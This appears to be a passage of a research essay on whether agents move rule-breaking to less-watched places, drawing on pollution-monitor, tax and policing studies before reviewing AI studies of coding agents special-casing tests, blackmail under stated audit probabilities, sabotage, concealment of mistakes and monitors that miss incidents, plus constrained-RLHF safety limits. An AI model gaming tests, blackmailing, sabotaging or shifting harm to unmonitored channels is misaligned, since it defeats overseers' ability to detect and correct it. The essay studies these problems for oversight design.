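In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge, causing days of traffic jams. Around the same time, an air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City stopped collecting data for 13 days, its longest gap since it was installed a decade earlier. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined whether this monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air.

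The researchers had no fixed calendar to work with, so they used pollution alerts, which state and local agencies issue based on their own forecasts. The Jersey City monitor normally collected data on 88% of days. Across 21 alerts, that figure fell by 10 percentage points in the week around the alert, and by nearly 29 points on the day of the alert and the day before. As a placebo test, they replaced the alerts with 5,000 sets of 21 random dates. Only 1.4% of these sets produced a weekly change as large as the real one.

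They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors. About 12% showed a statistically significant change, versus the 5% expected by chance, so a large share of the flagged monitors may be false alarms. But the excess came from monitors that stopped more often around alerts, and the flagged monitors were clustered. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area but very few of the many in Chicago and Philadelphia. Monitors in counties violating a national limit were also more likely to be flagged. The remaining monitors showed no drop around alerts.

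Bad weather could both trigger an alert and knock out a monitor. To check, Mu and colleagues trained several machine-learning models to predict days with missing readings from weather data. None did better than always guessing that the monitor would work.

EPA officials suggested another innocent explanation, that local staff may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the peaks they were supposed to record. Whatever the motive, the gaps make the air look cleaner in the official record than it was. Readings from nearby monitors indicate that fine particles would have exceeded 15 micrograms on about 23% of the days that the flagged monitors missed.

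### The Inspector General's national comparison

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looks for similar patterns at 1,187 sites across the country from 2014 to 2020. It compares fine-particle levels on days when each site was collecting data with levels on days when it was offline. The daily levels come from a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground readings.

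Pollution was about 4% higher when monitoring sites that sample daily were offline, and about 9% higher when sites that sample every third day were offline. The results for sites that sample every sixth day were inconclusive.

Zou found almost the reverse, with a clear gap at one-in-six sites, very little at one-in-three sites and none at daily sites. Part of the difference may come from how offline days were defined. Zou used the planned calendar, whereas the Inspector General's office used the days on which monitors actually ran. A daily monitor is offline only when something has gone wrong or somebody has switched it off, so the 4% could reflect the kind of shutdown that Mu and colleagues describe.

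The figure could also have nothing to do with strategy. The office compared averages without adjusting for season or location, and it did not remove days with wildfire smoke. Its pollution estimates also come from a model built partly on ground monitor data, so they are less independent of the monitors than satellite readings are. The model's errors may therefore differ between days with a monitor reading and days without one.

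The site-by-site results are more persuasive for intermittent sites than for daily ones. Of 423 intermittent sites, 151 had significantly dirtier air when offline and 17 had significantly dirtier air when running. Of 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly dirtier air when offline and 24 when running, which gives no sign that daily sites generally miss dirty days.

At 31 of the 173 sites where the air is dirtier when the monitor is offline, recorded levels are within the current limit of 9 micrograms, but correcting for the gap would put them over it and change the area's legal status. A 2017 study estimated that breaking a national air standard could cost the San Antonio area's economy up to $27.5 billion, even in the mildest category of violation.

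The EPA has little chance of catching such gaps by reading the data. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the air agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

The office recommended that the EPA restrict the sampling calendar, which it had posted online every year since at least 2001, to the agencies and laboratories that need it. It also recommended regularly screening sites against satellite or similar data. The EPA stopped posting future calendars in December 2024 and agreed to build a screening tool by the end of January 2026. It said that its own analyses did not support the office's findings, but it did not share those analyses with the office. Industry representatives had told the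 EPA that it would not be economical for plants to plan production around the calendar. The office did not identify malicious behaviour at any particular site.

### Hiding the same money elsewhere

A taxpayer can move a violation by misreporting a different line on the return. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority chose half of them at random for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

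Danish employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax authority, so it can easily notice when a taxpayer leaves them out. It relies on taxpayers themselves to report most self-employment income. Audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that others reported for them, and roughly 40% of the income that only they were responsible for reporting. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that others reported.

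The audits provide the independent measure, and random selection replaces the calendar. Income reported by third parties serves as a placebo because the authority already checks it, so the threat of an audit adds little. Audits miss some hidden income, so the true difference is probably larger.

The Danish results show where people cheat, and they fit the price rule well, but they don't show anyone moving a violation. When the tax authority watches salaries, someone who has only a salary cannot turn it into self-employment income to escape scrutiny.

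*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than the tax authority's other information implied. When the authority notified them of the discrepancy, firms that amended their returns declared more revenue, and they tended to match the authority's figure if the notice gave one. But they also raised their claimed costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected very little extra tax.

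Some of those costs may have been real, since a firm that keeps sales off its books may keep the related purchases off too. But the authority had better information about revenue than about costs, and the claimed costs rose almost enough to offset the correction to revenue.

*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) found a similar pattern among importers in the Philippines. The government extended inspections to smaller shipments, but only for goods from certain countries. Importers of those goods then made more use of special export zones, which are duty-free. Imports from other countries served as the comparison. The inspections reduced the type of evasion they targeted, but Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as expected if setting up a new route has a fixed cost.

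### Crime around the corner

Research on policing is more encouraging. A small number of streets usually account for much of a city's crime, and police often concentrate patrols on these "hot spots". *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of the practice. Crime generally fell in the places that got extra attention. Where researchers also measured the surrounding area, crime there was more likely to fall than to rise.

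Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does crime just move around the corner?*, studied two sites in Jersey City where police had cracked down on drug dealing and prostitution. They sent trained observers to watch the surrounding streets, so they did not have to rely on police records, and found little sign that the offences had moved there. Offenders told them that moving was hard because it meant leaving familiar ground and sometimes entering someone else's territory.

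Offenders also don't know exactly where the extra patrols begin and end, so someone who notices more police on one street may reasonably suspect there are more on the next.

Displacement is easy to miss. Suppose extra patrols prevent 1,000 crimes and all of them reappear across 5,000 other streets. Those streets gain an average of one-fifth of a crime each, which would be hard to detect in a study of a few dozen hot spots. Many studies also look only at the immediate surroundings, so they would miss burglaries that moved across town.

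*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment. In 2016 the city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither, for eight months. The direct effects on crime were modest and imprecise, and property crime appeared to move to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than about 2% or 3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city. Theft may move more easily than violent crime because people plan it more carefully, so thieves are more willing to look for another street.

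In the three-job example, the same agent can produce both a spread of benefits and displacement. Under the detected-harm budget, the agent takes 100 shortcuts in C and 25 in B. Suppose the overseer doubles the checks in C from 5 to 10 a day and changes nothing else. The 100 shortcuts in C now use the whole budget, so the agent keeps them and gives up the 25 in B. If the overseer doubles the checks in C again, to 20, B becomes the better place to break the rule, and the agent takes 50 shortcuts in B and none in C.

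| Checks per day in C | Shortcuts in B | Shortcuts in C | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A researcher who used B as an untreated comparison group would misjudge both changes. After the first change, violations fell in B but not in C, so the extra checks would seem to have made things worse. After the second, violations fell by 100 in C and rose by 50 in B, so the checks would seem to have prevented 150 violations, although the total fell by only 50. To measure the effect of extra checks, the researcher needs the total number of violations across every place the agent could use.

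### What separates the cases

Violations moved most clearly where moving them was easy. An Ecuadorian firm only had to change another number on the same form. Philippine importers had to set up a new route, and the shift was larger for products with more duty to avoid. In Jersey City, moving meant giving up a familiar place to do business, and Danish employees had no unwatched place to move their wages.

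People and firms can also move violations more easily when they know when and where checks will happen. American counties knew the dates a year ahead, and ships' crews know when it is dark. Live data can help even more. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company that received near real-time data from Texas, at five-minute intervals, in 2017. According to a news report, the company used the data to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less pollution. Oklahoma gave similar access to another of the company's plants, then withdrew it after receiving an allegation that a company was adjusting its operations to avoid readings above the national limits.

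A capable optimizer would often be more like the Ecuadorian firms than Jersey City's drug dealers in both respects. It has no home street or regular customers, and a shortcut may be as easy to take in one kind of job as in another. It can also learn from its scores when violations are penalized, as the gridworld agents did, so it doesn't need a published calendar. An optimizer that learns the monitoring rates accurately would also be less likely to assume that extra checks in one place mean extra checks nearby, so overseers should not count on those checks to reduce violations in neighboring areas, as extra policing often does.

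The evidence on Danish employees suggests a way to prevent displacement. If an agent's tools and permissions confine it to closely checked work, it may have nowhere else to break the rule, however good it is at optimizing.

An agent comfortably inside its budget has little reason to move violations, so a test for displacement at that point may find none, as in Zou's counties with clean air. The same agent could still exploit the gaps in oversight under pressure.

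## Whether AI systems respond to how closely they are watched

The field studies involved people and firms, who already know what an inspection is and what penalties it can bring. An AI system might respond to oversight in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. It might behave differently when it has reason to think someone is observing it. It might break rules less often as the stated chance of a check rises. And if it has a total allowance of harm, it might move its violations to the tasks with the fewest checks. Researchers have often tested whether models react to observation, with mixed results. They have rarely tested whether models respond to the stated chance of a check, and no published test appears to examine whether a model with a total allowance moves its violations to less-checked tasks.

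### Telling a model that someone will look

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave AI coding agents tasks that each had a written specification and a set of tests. One test in each set requires a wrong answer, so a program can pass them all only by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions and reran the 60 tasks.

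| What the added sentence told the model | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| (no added sentence) | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded" | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The notices did not measurably impair the model's honest work. On ordinary versions of 30 of the tasks, it passed 28 or 29 with or without the notices.

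The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the others may have worked partly by reminding the model that cheating was unwelcome. Ghosh's data cannot distinguish this effect from that of the model expecting to get caught.

Other models respond less. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents cheated less overall when a note told them that an auditor would look at all their file changes, but the reduction fell short of the researchers' preregistered threshold and came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen did not respond, even though deterrence had featured most often in their reasons for refusing shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas.

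Telling agents that they are monitored can increase the behaviour the notice is meant to discourage. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams of three, gave each agent an impossible coding task and told them not to discuss their tasks in the team chat. Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents posted about their task, compared with 3.2% in the others. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to "the team lead", so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone who could help. Cheating on the tasks themselves was about 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the monitored teams, but the notice covered only the chat, and the researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test.

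Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in these teams, although it cheated on 39 of 90 similar tasks in Ghosh's first study. That left no cheating for a monitoring notice to reduce. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, so there was no sign that the notice reduced its cheating. The effect of monitoring therefore depends heavily on which model and instructions a researcher chooses.

Some comparisons of "watched" and "unwatched" models do not isolate the effect of observation on rule-breaking. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often models mention hints that influenced their answers. They did so 21.8% of the time when told that someone was observing their reasoning and 20.7% otherwise, which was not a significant difference. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) studied the style in which agents debate. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026), the prompt for the watched condition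 also threatens the model with permanent deletion, so any effect would not be attributable to observation alone.

A passive observer may make little difference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long operations tasks that they could not finish without breaking a documented constraint. Making the models more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with the model or expressed trust in it. It fell back to roughly its earlier level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. Unlike a notice about a later review, this kind of questioning can stop a violation before it happens.

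### Blackmail at five audit probabilities

The main study of stated probabilities uses a scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025). A model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails it reads show that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model can send messages without approval, and nobody has asked it to threaten anyone. *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated companies, and many attempted blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version.

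*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a model's behavior as blackmail only if the model contacts a person and implies that it will reveal information unless they comply. Thinking about a threat doesn't count, and neither does passing the information to somebody else.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 study, added an audit probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95% to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. It tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. As the probability increased, the models also engaged with it more in their written reasoning.

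One possible explanation is that a high audit probability makes the scenario look like a test. The researchers examined this by telling the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Sonnet 4's rate fell to about its level under high-probability monitoring, R1's fell partway, and Opus 4's barely changed. Suspicion of a test could therefore account for much of the effect in Sonnet 4, but it is a poor explanation for Opus 4.

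The researchers also specified who or what the model's behaviour would harm. In one version the engineering team would lose their jobs, and in another the company would deactivate other instances of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but did not consistently change their behaviour. This makes it less likely that they were responding to the audit probability only because it sounded like a warning.

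The results fit the general idea of deterrence, but they don't establish that the models weighed expected gains against expected penalties. Like the firms in the permit market, a model that did so would attempt blackmail only when the audit probability was below some threshold. If that threshold varied from run to run, the average rate of blackmail would decline gradually as the audit probability rose. The rate could also decline gradually if the model treated a higher audit probability as a stronger hint about what its instructions permit.

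The effect of low checking rates matters most to an overseer who can check few acts. Someone who can check one act in ten would benefit if misbehavior dropped as the share of acts checked rose from 0 to 10%, but not if it dropped only between 50 and 95%, since that would require checking most acts.

Each run gave the model one executive it could threaten and one stated audit probability. The study can therefore measure how much the stated probability reduces violations, but it cannot detect displacement, because the model had no less-watched executive to threaten instead. The scoring rule could also miss a change in the type of harm. If a higher audit probability led a model to leak the affair to colleagues instead of threatening the executive, a count of blackmail alone would fall even though the model still caused harm.

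The three models are also from 2025. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A current model that never attempts blackmail would show no effect at any probability.

Lynch and Hughes's newer scenarios still produce serious misbehaviour. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an AI experiment that it objected to. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspecting a test did not visibly deter it, though the groups are too small to show much.

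### Recklessness without concealment

If AI systems mostly broke rules where they didn't expect to be checked, some of the worst incidents of 2026 should show signs of it. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

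Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their surroundings were real.

Replaying the incidents with small changes supports this account. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In replays from that incident, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time, sometimes only by reading pages. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The banner and the note made clear what the model was not allowed to do, as Ghosh's most effective sentence did, but none of the changes altered the chance of a check.

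Reminding a model which systems are within an exercise can quickly lose its effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic gave this reminder immediately before the model's next action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The assessment includes one comparison of stated observation with stated privacy. Anthropic paused replays of the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under the ordinary wording, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a November review of AI incidents, also reports that the model was more candid when told that no outside observer would see its answers, but it cites the same experiment and so is not additional evidence.

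Mythos 5 was more candid in private, which means that the answers an overseer reads understate the harm. An overseer who measured violations by asking the agent about them would impose a detected-harm budget. The experiment also covers only what the model admitted, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have attacked fewer systems if it had expected a review.

Asking for a report can work much better than this. In Ghosh's first study, the model disclosed all 55 cheats when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

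The models in Anthropic's incidents did not conceal what they did, which is evidence that they were not plotting to evade their overseers, but not all of the year's incidents fit this pattern. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a UK AI Security Institute test, which Anthropic's assessment does not cover, where an agent altered its earlier activity to appear harmless after someone challenged it.

Displacement also doesn't require concealment. The agent in the three-job example takes its shortcuts in job C, where checks are rare, without hiding any of them. A check can also fail without deliberate deception. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

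### Probabilities in a prompt and rates learned in training

Telling a model in a prompt that it has a 5% chance of being monitored tests how it responds to that statement. Its response may differ from how it would behave after learning from what actually happens to it in training.

A model may not believe the audit probability it is told. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling someone they are unwatched gives them a claim they can doubt, unlike never raising the subject. A stated audit probability of zero is therefore not a neutral baseline. It might encourage a model to break the rule, or make it wonder why anyone would mention audits.

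Training gives an agent far more experience than one conversation can. An agent that commits 20 violations would escape detection on all of them about 36% of the time at a monitoring rate of 5%, but only about 1% of the time at 20%. Thousands of attempts in training easily provide enough evidence to distinguish the two rates, even if the model would treat "5%" and "20%" alike in a prompt. The gridworld experiments showed that an agent can learn from recorded penalties without any idea that it is being watched.

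Conversely, a model may respond strongly to the word "audit" because people in its training text fear audits, although nothing in its own training depended on one. Its response to a prompt that mentions an audit would then reveal little about where it breaks rules when no one mentions checking.

According to OpenAI, a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it will behave well only when it believes this, and might misbehave if it wrongly concludes that nobody is watching. So if a model responded strongly to stated probabilities of monitoring, notices would be more useful to an overseer, but there would also be reason to worry about what the model does without them.

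Lemieux and Abouzeid report that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor covering 20% of samples caught the behaviour six weeks later. If the monitor had covered a random 20% from the start, its chance of missing all of the first 50 instances would have been about 1 in 70,000. The low monitoring rate alone would therefore not explain the delay unless the behaviour was very rare.

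The case shows that a bad habit can develop under partial monitoring. It doesn't show displacement, because a model that cannot distinguish monitored samples from unmonitored ones cannot shift the habit to the unmonitored ones. Training against a check can still change what the check can detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful to monitors.

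### A direct test of displacement

Ghosh came closest to testing whether violations move to unmonitored channels. The model was told that the session was recorded and given a second tool that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, never through the second tool, compared with 6 when it had the notice alone and 24 when it had neither.

This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the worry, at least for one model. The study could reliably detect a full return to the original rate of cheating, but had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that large. The model also had no total allowance, so avoiding a check in one place freed up nothing to spend in another.

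Lemieux and Abouzeid identify some real sequences that resemble displacement. In one, agents rebuilt a shared message board four days after an OpenAI repair erased it. Those agents were replacing something they had lost, and nothing indicates that they were choosing between places with different monitoring rates. The review covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

The three kinds of job could supply a direct test. An experimenter would simulate 300 jobs a day in which shortcuts harm nobody real, and record every shortcut. The gains and the daily allowance of 10 units would be the same as before. In some runs every shortcut would count against the allowance, and in others only those found by checks. The experimenter would then change the monitoring rates while keeping the gains fixed. The price rule makes these predictions:

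| What counts against the allowance | Monitoring rates in A, B and C | Shortcuts in A | Shortcuts in B | Shortcuts in C | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shortcut | Any | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Detected shortcuts | 25%, 25%, 25% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Detected shortcuts | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Detected shortcuts | 50%, 20%, 5% | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Detected shortcuts | 5%, 20%, 50% | 100 | 25 | 0 | 125 |

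The most informative step is to start with equal rates and add 25 checks in A. A model that follows the price rule will move all 40 shortcuts to B, leaving total harm unchanged. A model that becomes more careful when it sees more checking will take fewer shortcuts in A without taking more in B.

The placebo would be runs in which every shortcut counts, because monitoring rates do not affect the allowance in those runs. If a model still avoided A when the checks increased, it would be reacting to the checks themselves rather than to their effect on its allowance.

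The experimenter should state the rates in the prompt in some runs. In others, separate copies of the model would train under each set of rates without being told what they were. Comparing the two would show whether results from prompting predict what the model learns in training.

Some models may refuse every shortcut, as the Claude models did in Ozer's teams, and the experiment would then not show where violations go. Telling models that they are free to use the allowance would help, but it would also make a shortcut less like a violation, so more than one wording is worth testing. Models may also suspect that they are being tested. That could reduce shortcuts everywhere, but it gives them no obvious reason to move shortcuts from A to B when only the checks in A have changed.

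## Writing a limit that cannot be met by hiding harm

An overseer usually has to write a limit before anyone knows whether a particular agent would exploit it. The wording determines which harms count and how they add up. Most research on safety limits is about how to add up harms, on the assumption that every act gets a harm score. The resulting limits can all fail when the overseer sees only some of the acts.

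### An average over many replies

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the comparison in two. People ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, R, and a cost model, C. A cost above zero means the reply is harmful. The further the cost falls below zero, the safer the reply.

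They first wrote down a limit on every reply:

maximize E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every reply y

Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible reply, so Dai and colleagues trained their model under a limit on the average instead:

maximize E[R(y, x)], subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. As in other constrained problems, the algorithm adjusts a penalty λ on each unit of cost until the average meets the limit. Three years later, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard objective for training a language model under a safety limit.

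Limiting the average cost of replies, rather than the cost of every reply, weakens the limit more in Safe RLHF than it would elsewhere, because costs in Safe RLHF can be negative. A very safe reply can therefore offset a harmful one. In the definitions that Wachi and colleagues collect, a cost lies between 0 and 1, so harmless acts cannot offset harmful ones.

### Safe replies that pay for unsafe ones

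Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 is within a limit of zero, even though the second reply is harmful.

The same thing happened in training. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, because once the average is acceptable, the algorithm has little left to improve except helpfulness.

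The limit failed because credit from some prompts offset harm on others. Missing checks were not the cause, since the cost model had scored every reply.

Their remedy is to replace C with max(C, 0), so that a safe reply counts as zero however safe it is. Because no reply can now count as less than zero, the average can be zero only if every reply counts as zero. Limiting the new average to zero is therefore the same as applying the original limit to every reply. In training, the algorithm splits each batch into safe replies and unsafe ones, whose cost is above zero. It uses the safe replies only to improve helpfulness, and the unsafe ones both to improve helpfulness and to reduce harm. The penalty λ rises, up to a maximum, as long as any unsafe replies remain.

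On Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, the share of safe replies rose from 44% to 91% under Safe RLHF and to 96% under the rectified penalty. On Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 42% to 77% and 91%, respectively. Helpfulness declined with Safe RLHF but improved slightly with the stricter rectified penalty.

Those figures come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. When GPT-4 judged replies to a different set of prompts, it rated 72% of the retrained Alpaca model's replies as safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. The ranking held up, but GPT-4 still considered more than a quarter of the retrained model's replies unsafe. A limit on "every reply" covers only the harm that the cost model recognizes.

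### Enforcing the same average more firmly

Two methods from 2025 keep the limit on the average and try to make it more reliable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with the risk that a model meets the limit on its training prompts by luck. They train under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

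Here τ is the limit and K grows with the confidence the designer wants. The algorithm then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned a model that broke the limit. However, every model passed the final test, so the trials did not show the algorithm rejecting a bad one.

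The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in testing. It also covers only the average, so a model that reliably produced costs of −10 and 5 would pass.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable λ with a fixed one and maximize

E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

where d is now the highest average cost allowed. They prove that if no reward is larger than R_max, a penalty of at least R_max / ε keeps the average within ε of the limit. With rewards of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice they used a moderate λ that they chose by trial.

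This formula looks a lot like the rectified penalty, but it averages before removing negative values, which brings safety compensation back. Pandit and colleagues say explicitly that they enforce safety on average, and argue that a limit on each reply would make training brittle.

| Quantity under the limit | Value for replies with costs of −10 and 5 | Within a limit of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | Yes |
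| Average cost, with a negative average set to zero | 0 | Yes |
| Average of the costs, with negative costs set to zero | 2.5 | No |
| Highest cost of any reply | 5 | No |

Human judges still preferred their model to Safe RLHF about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the new method's own cost model classified 106 of their model's replies as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But the researchers had also retrained the cost model on plain safe-or-unsafe labels, so the fixed penalty may explain little of the improvement.

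### A separate price for each example

A limit on average harm penalizes every unit of harm equally, so an agent causes harm wherever it gains most per unit. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own limit and its own penalty weight, λ. The weight rises only on examples where the model still breaks the limit.

They also tried a simpler fix, tightening a single average limit, but in a search-ranking task the largest violations stayed about as large. Raising a fixed penalty also reduced moderate violations and left the largest ones in place. With separate limits, the average constraint score among the worst 5% of test examples was 2.4, compared with 120 under an average limit. In a task about refusing harmful requests, the scores were 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with an average limit.

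In this experiment, a model with the stricter, separate limits refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness, while a model with an average limit lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate. A single λ high enough to fix the hardest examples also constrains the model on examples that were already fine.

Some limits are impossible to meet on every example, perhaps because a label is wrong. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the algorithm loosen the limit on an example by an amount u, and add a penalty of β × u², averaged over all examples. A high β makes the limits nearly strict. Because the penalty is quadratic, one large exception is penalized more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, which discourages the algorithm from giving up on a few examples altogether. The experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may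 behave differently.

### Limits on single acts, bad outcomes and whole runs

For an agent that acts over many steps, a limit on each state or step corresponds to a limit on each reply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a limit on the expected cost at each step from a stricter limit that the actual cost must never exceed. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for something between the two. Its algorithm tracks the highest cost the agent has met so far and keeps it under a limit with high probability.

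A limit on each step stops the agent from concentrating harm in one act, but it does not control the total. In the three-job example, every shortcut does 1 unit of harm. A limit of 1 unit per job would permit all 300 shortcuts, and any lower limit would permit none. A designer who cares about both the worst act and the total needs two limits.

A designer may care mostly about whether anything goes wrong at all. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to limit the chance of that by limiting an expected total cost. Suppose a run has T + 1 steps and the chance of any unsafe step must not exceed δ. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). If N is the number of unsafe steps, the total cost is N − δ. If the expected total is at most zero, then E[N] ≤ δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than E[N], so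 it is also at most δ.

Safe steps earn credit here too, but the credit from a whole run can't exceed δ, so it can't offset much harm. The method is conservative. Suppose one run in 50 goes wrong and contains 10 unsafe steps. The chance of a run going wrong is 2%, but the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is 0.2, so a designer who would accept a 5% chance rejects a policy that meets that limit.

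A limit on harm in the worst cases addresses harms that are rare and severe. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the expected loss in the worst α% of cases. If 95 replies do no harm and 5 do 20 units of harm each, the average harm is 1 unit per reply, but the average over the worst 5% is 20.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. The method sorts a model's costs from lowest to highest, compares each with the cost at the same rank for the model before safety training, and rewards improvement. Giving all the weight to the highest costs produces a CVaR limit. With those weights, the cost model rated 97% of replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF.

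However, the trained reward model rated the replies as less helpful, and their average cost was somewhat higher than under Safe RLHF. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o mini preferred the tail-limited model 29% of the time and Safe RLHF 25% of the time. With three training runs, that gap is too small to mean much. The researchers suggest tail weights for uses such as medicine, where a designer might accept a less helpful model for fewer very bad replies.

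A budget can also apply to every run instead of the average run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce one by making the remaining budget part of what the agent observes. The remainder z starts at the full budget d and changes after each step:

z_next = (z − cost of the step) / γ

where γ is the discount on future costs. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a very large penalty at every step. An ordinary agent chooses in the same way whether its budget is full or nearly gone, whereas this one can become more careful as the budget shrinks. The method requires costs that are never negative. Otherwise an agent that had overspent could earn its way back under the limit, which is safety compensation again.

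Finding the best policy under such strict limits can be hard. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) points to hardness results for limits that must hold with certainty at every step, and to algorithms that find approximate solutions.

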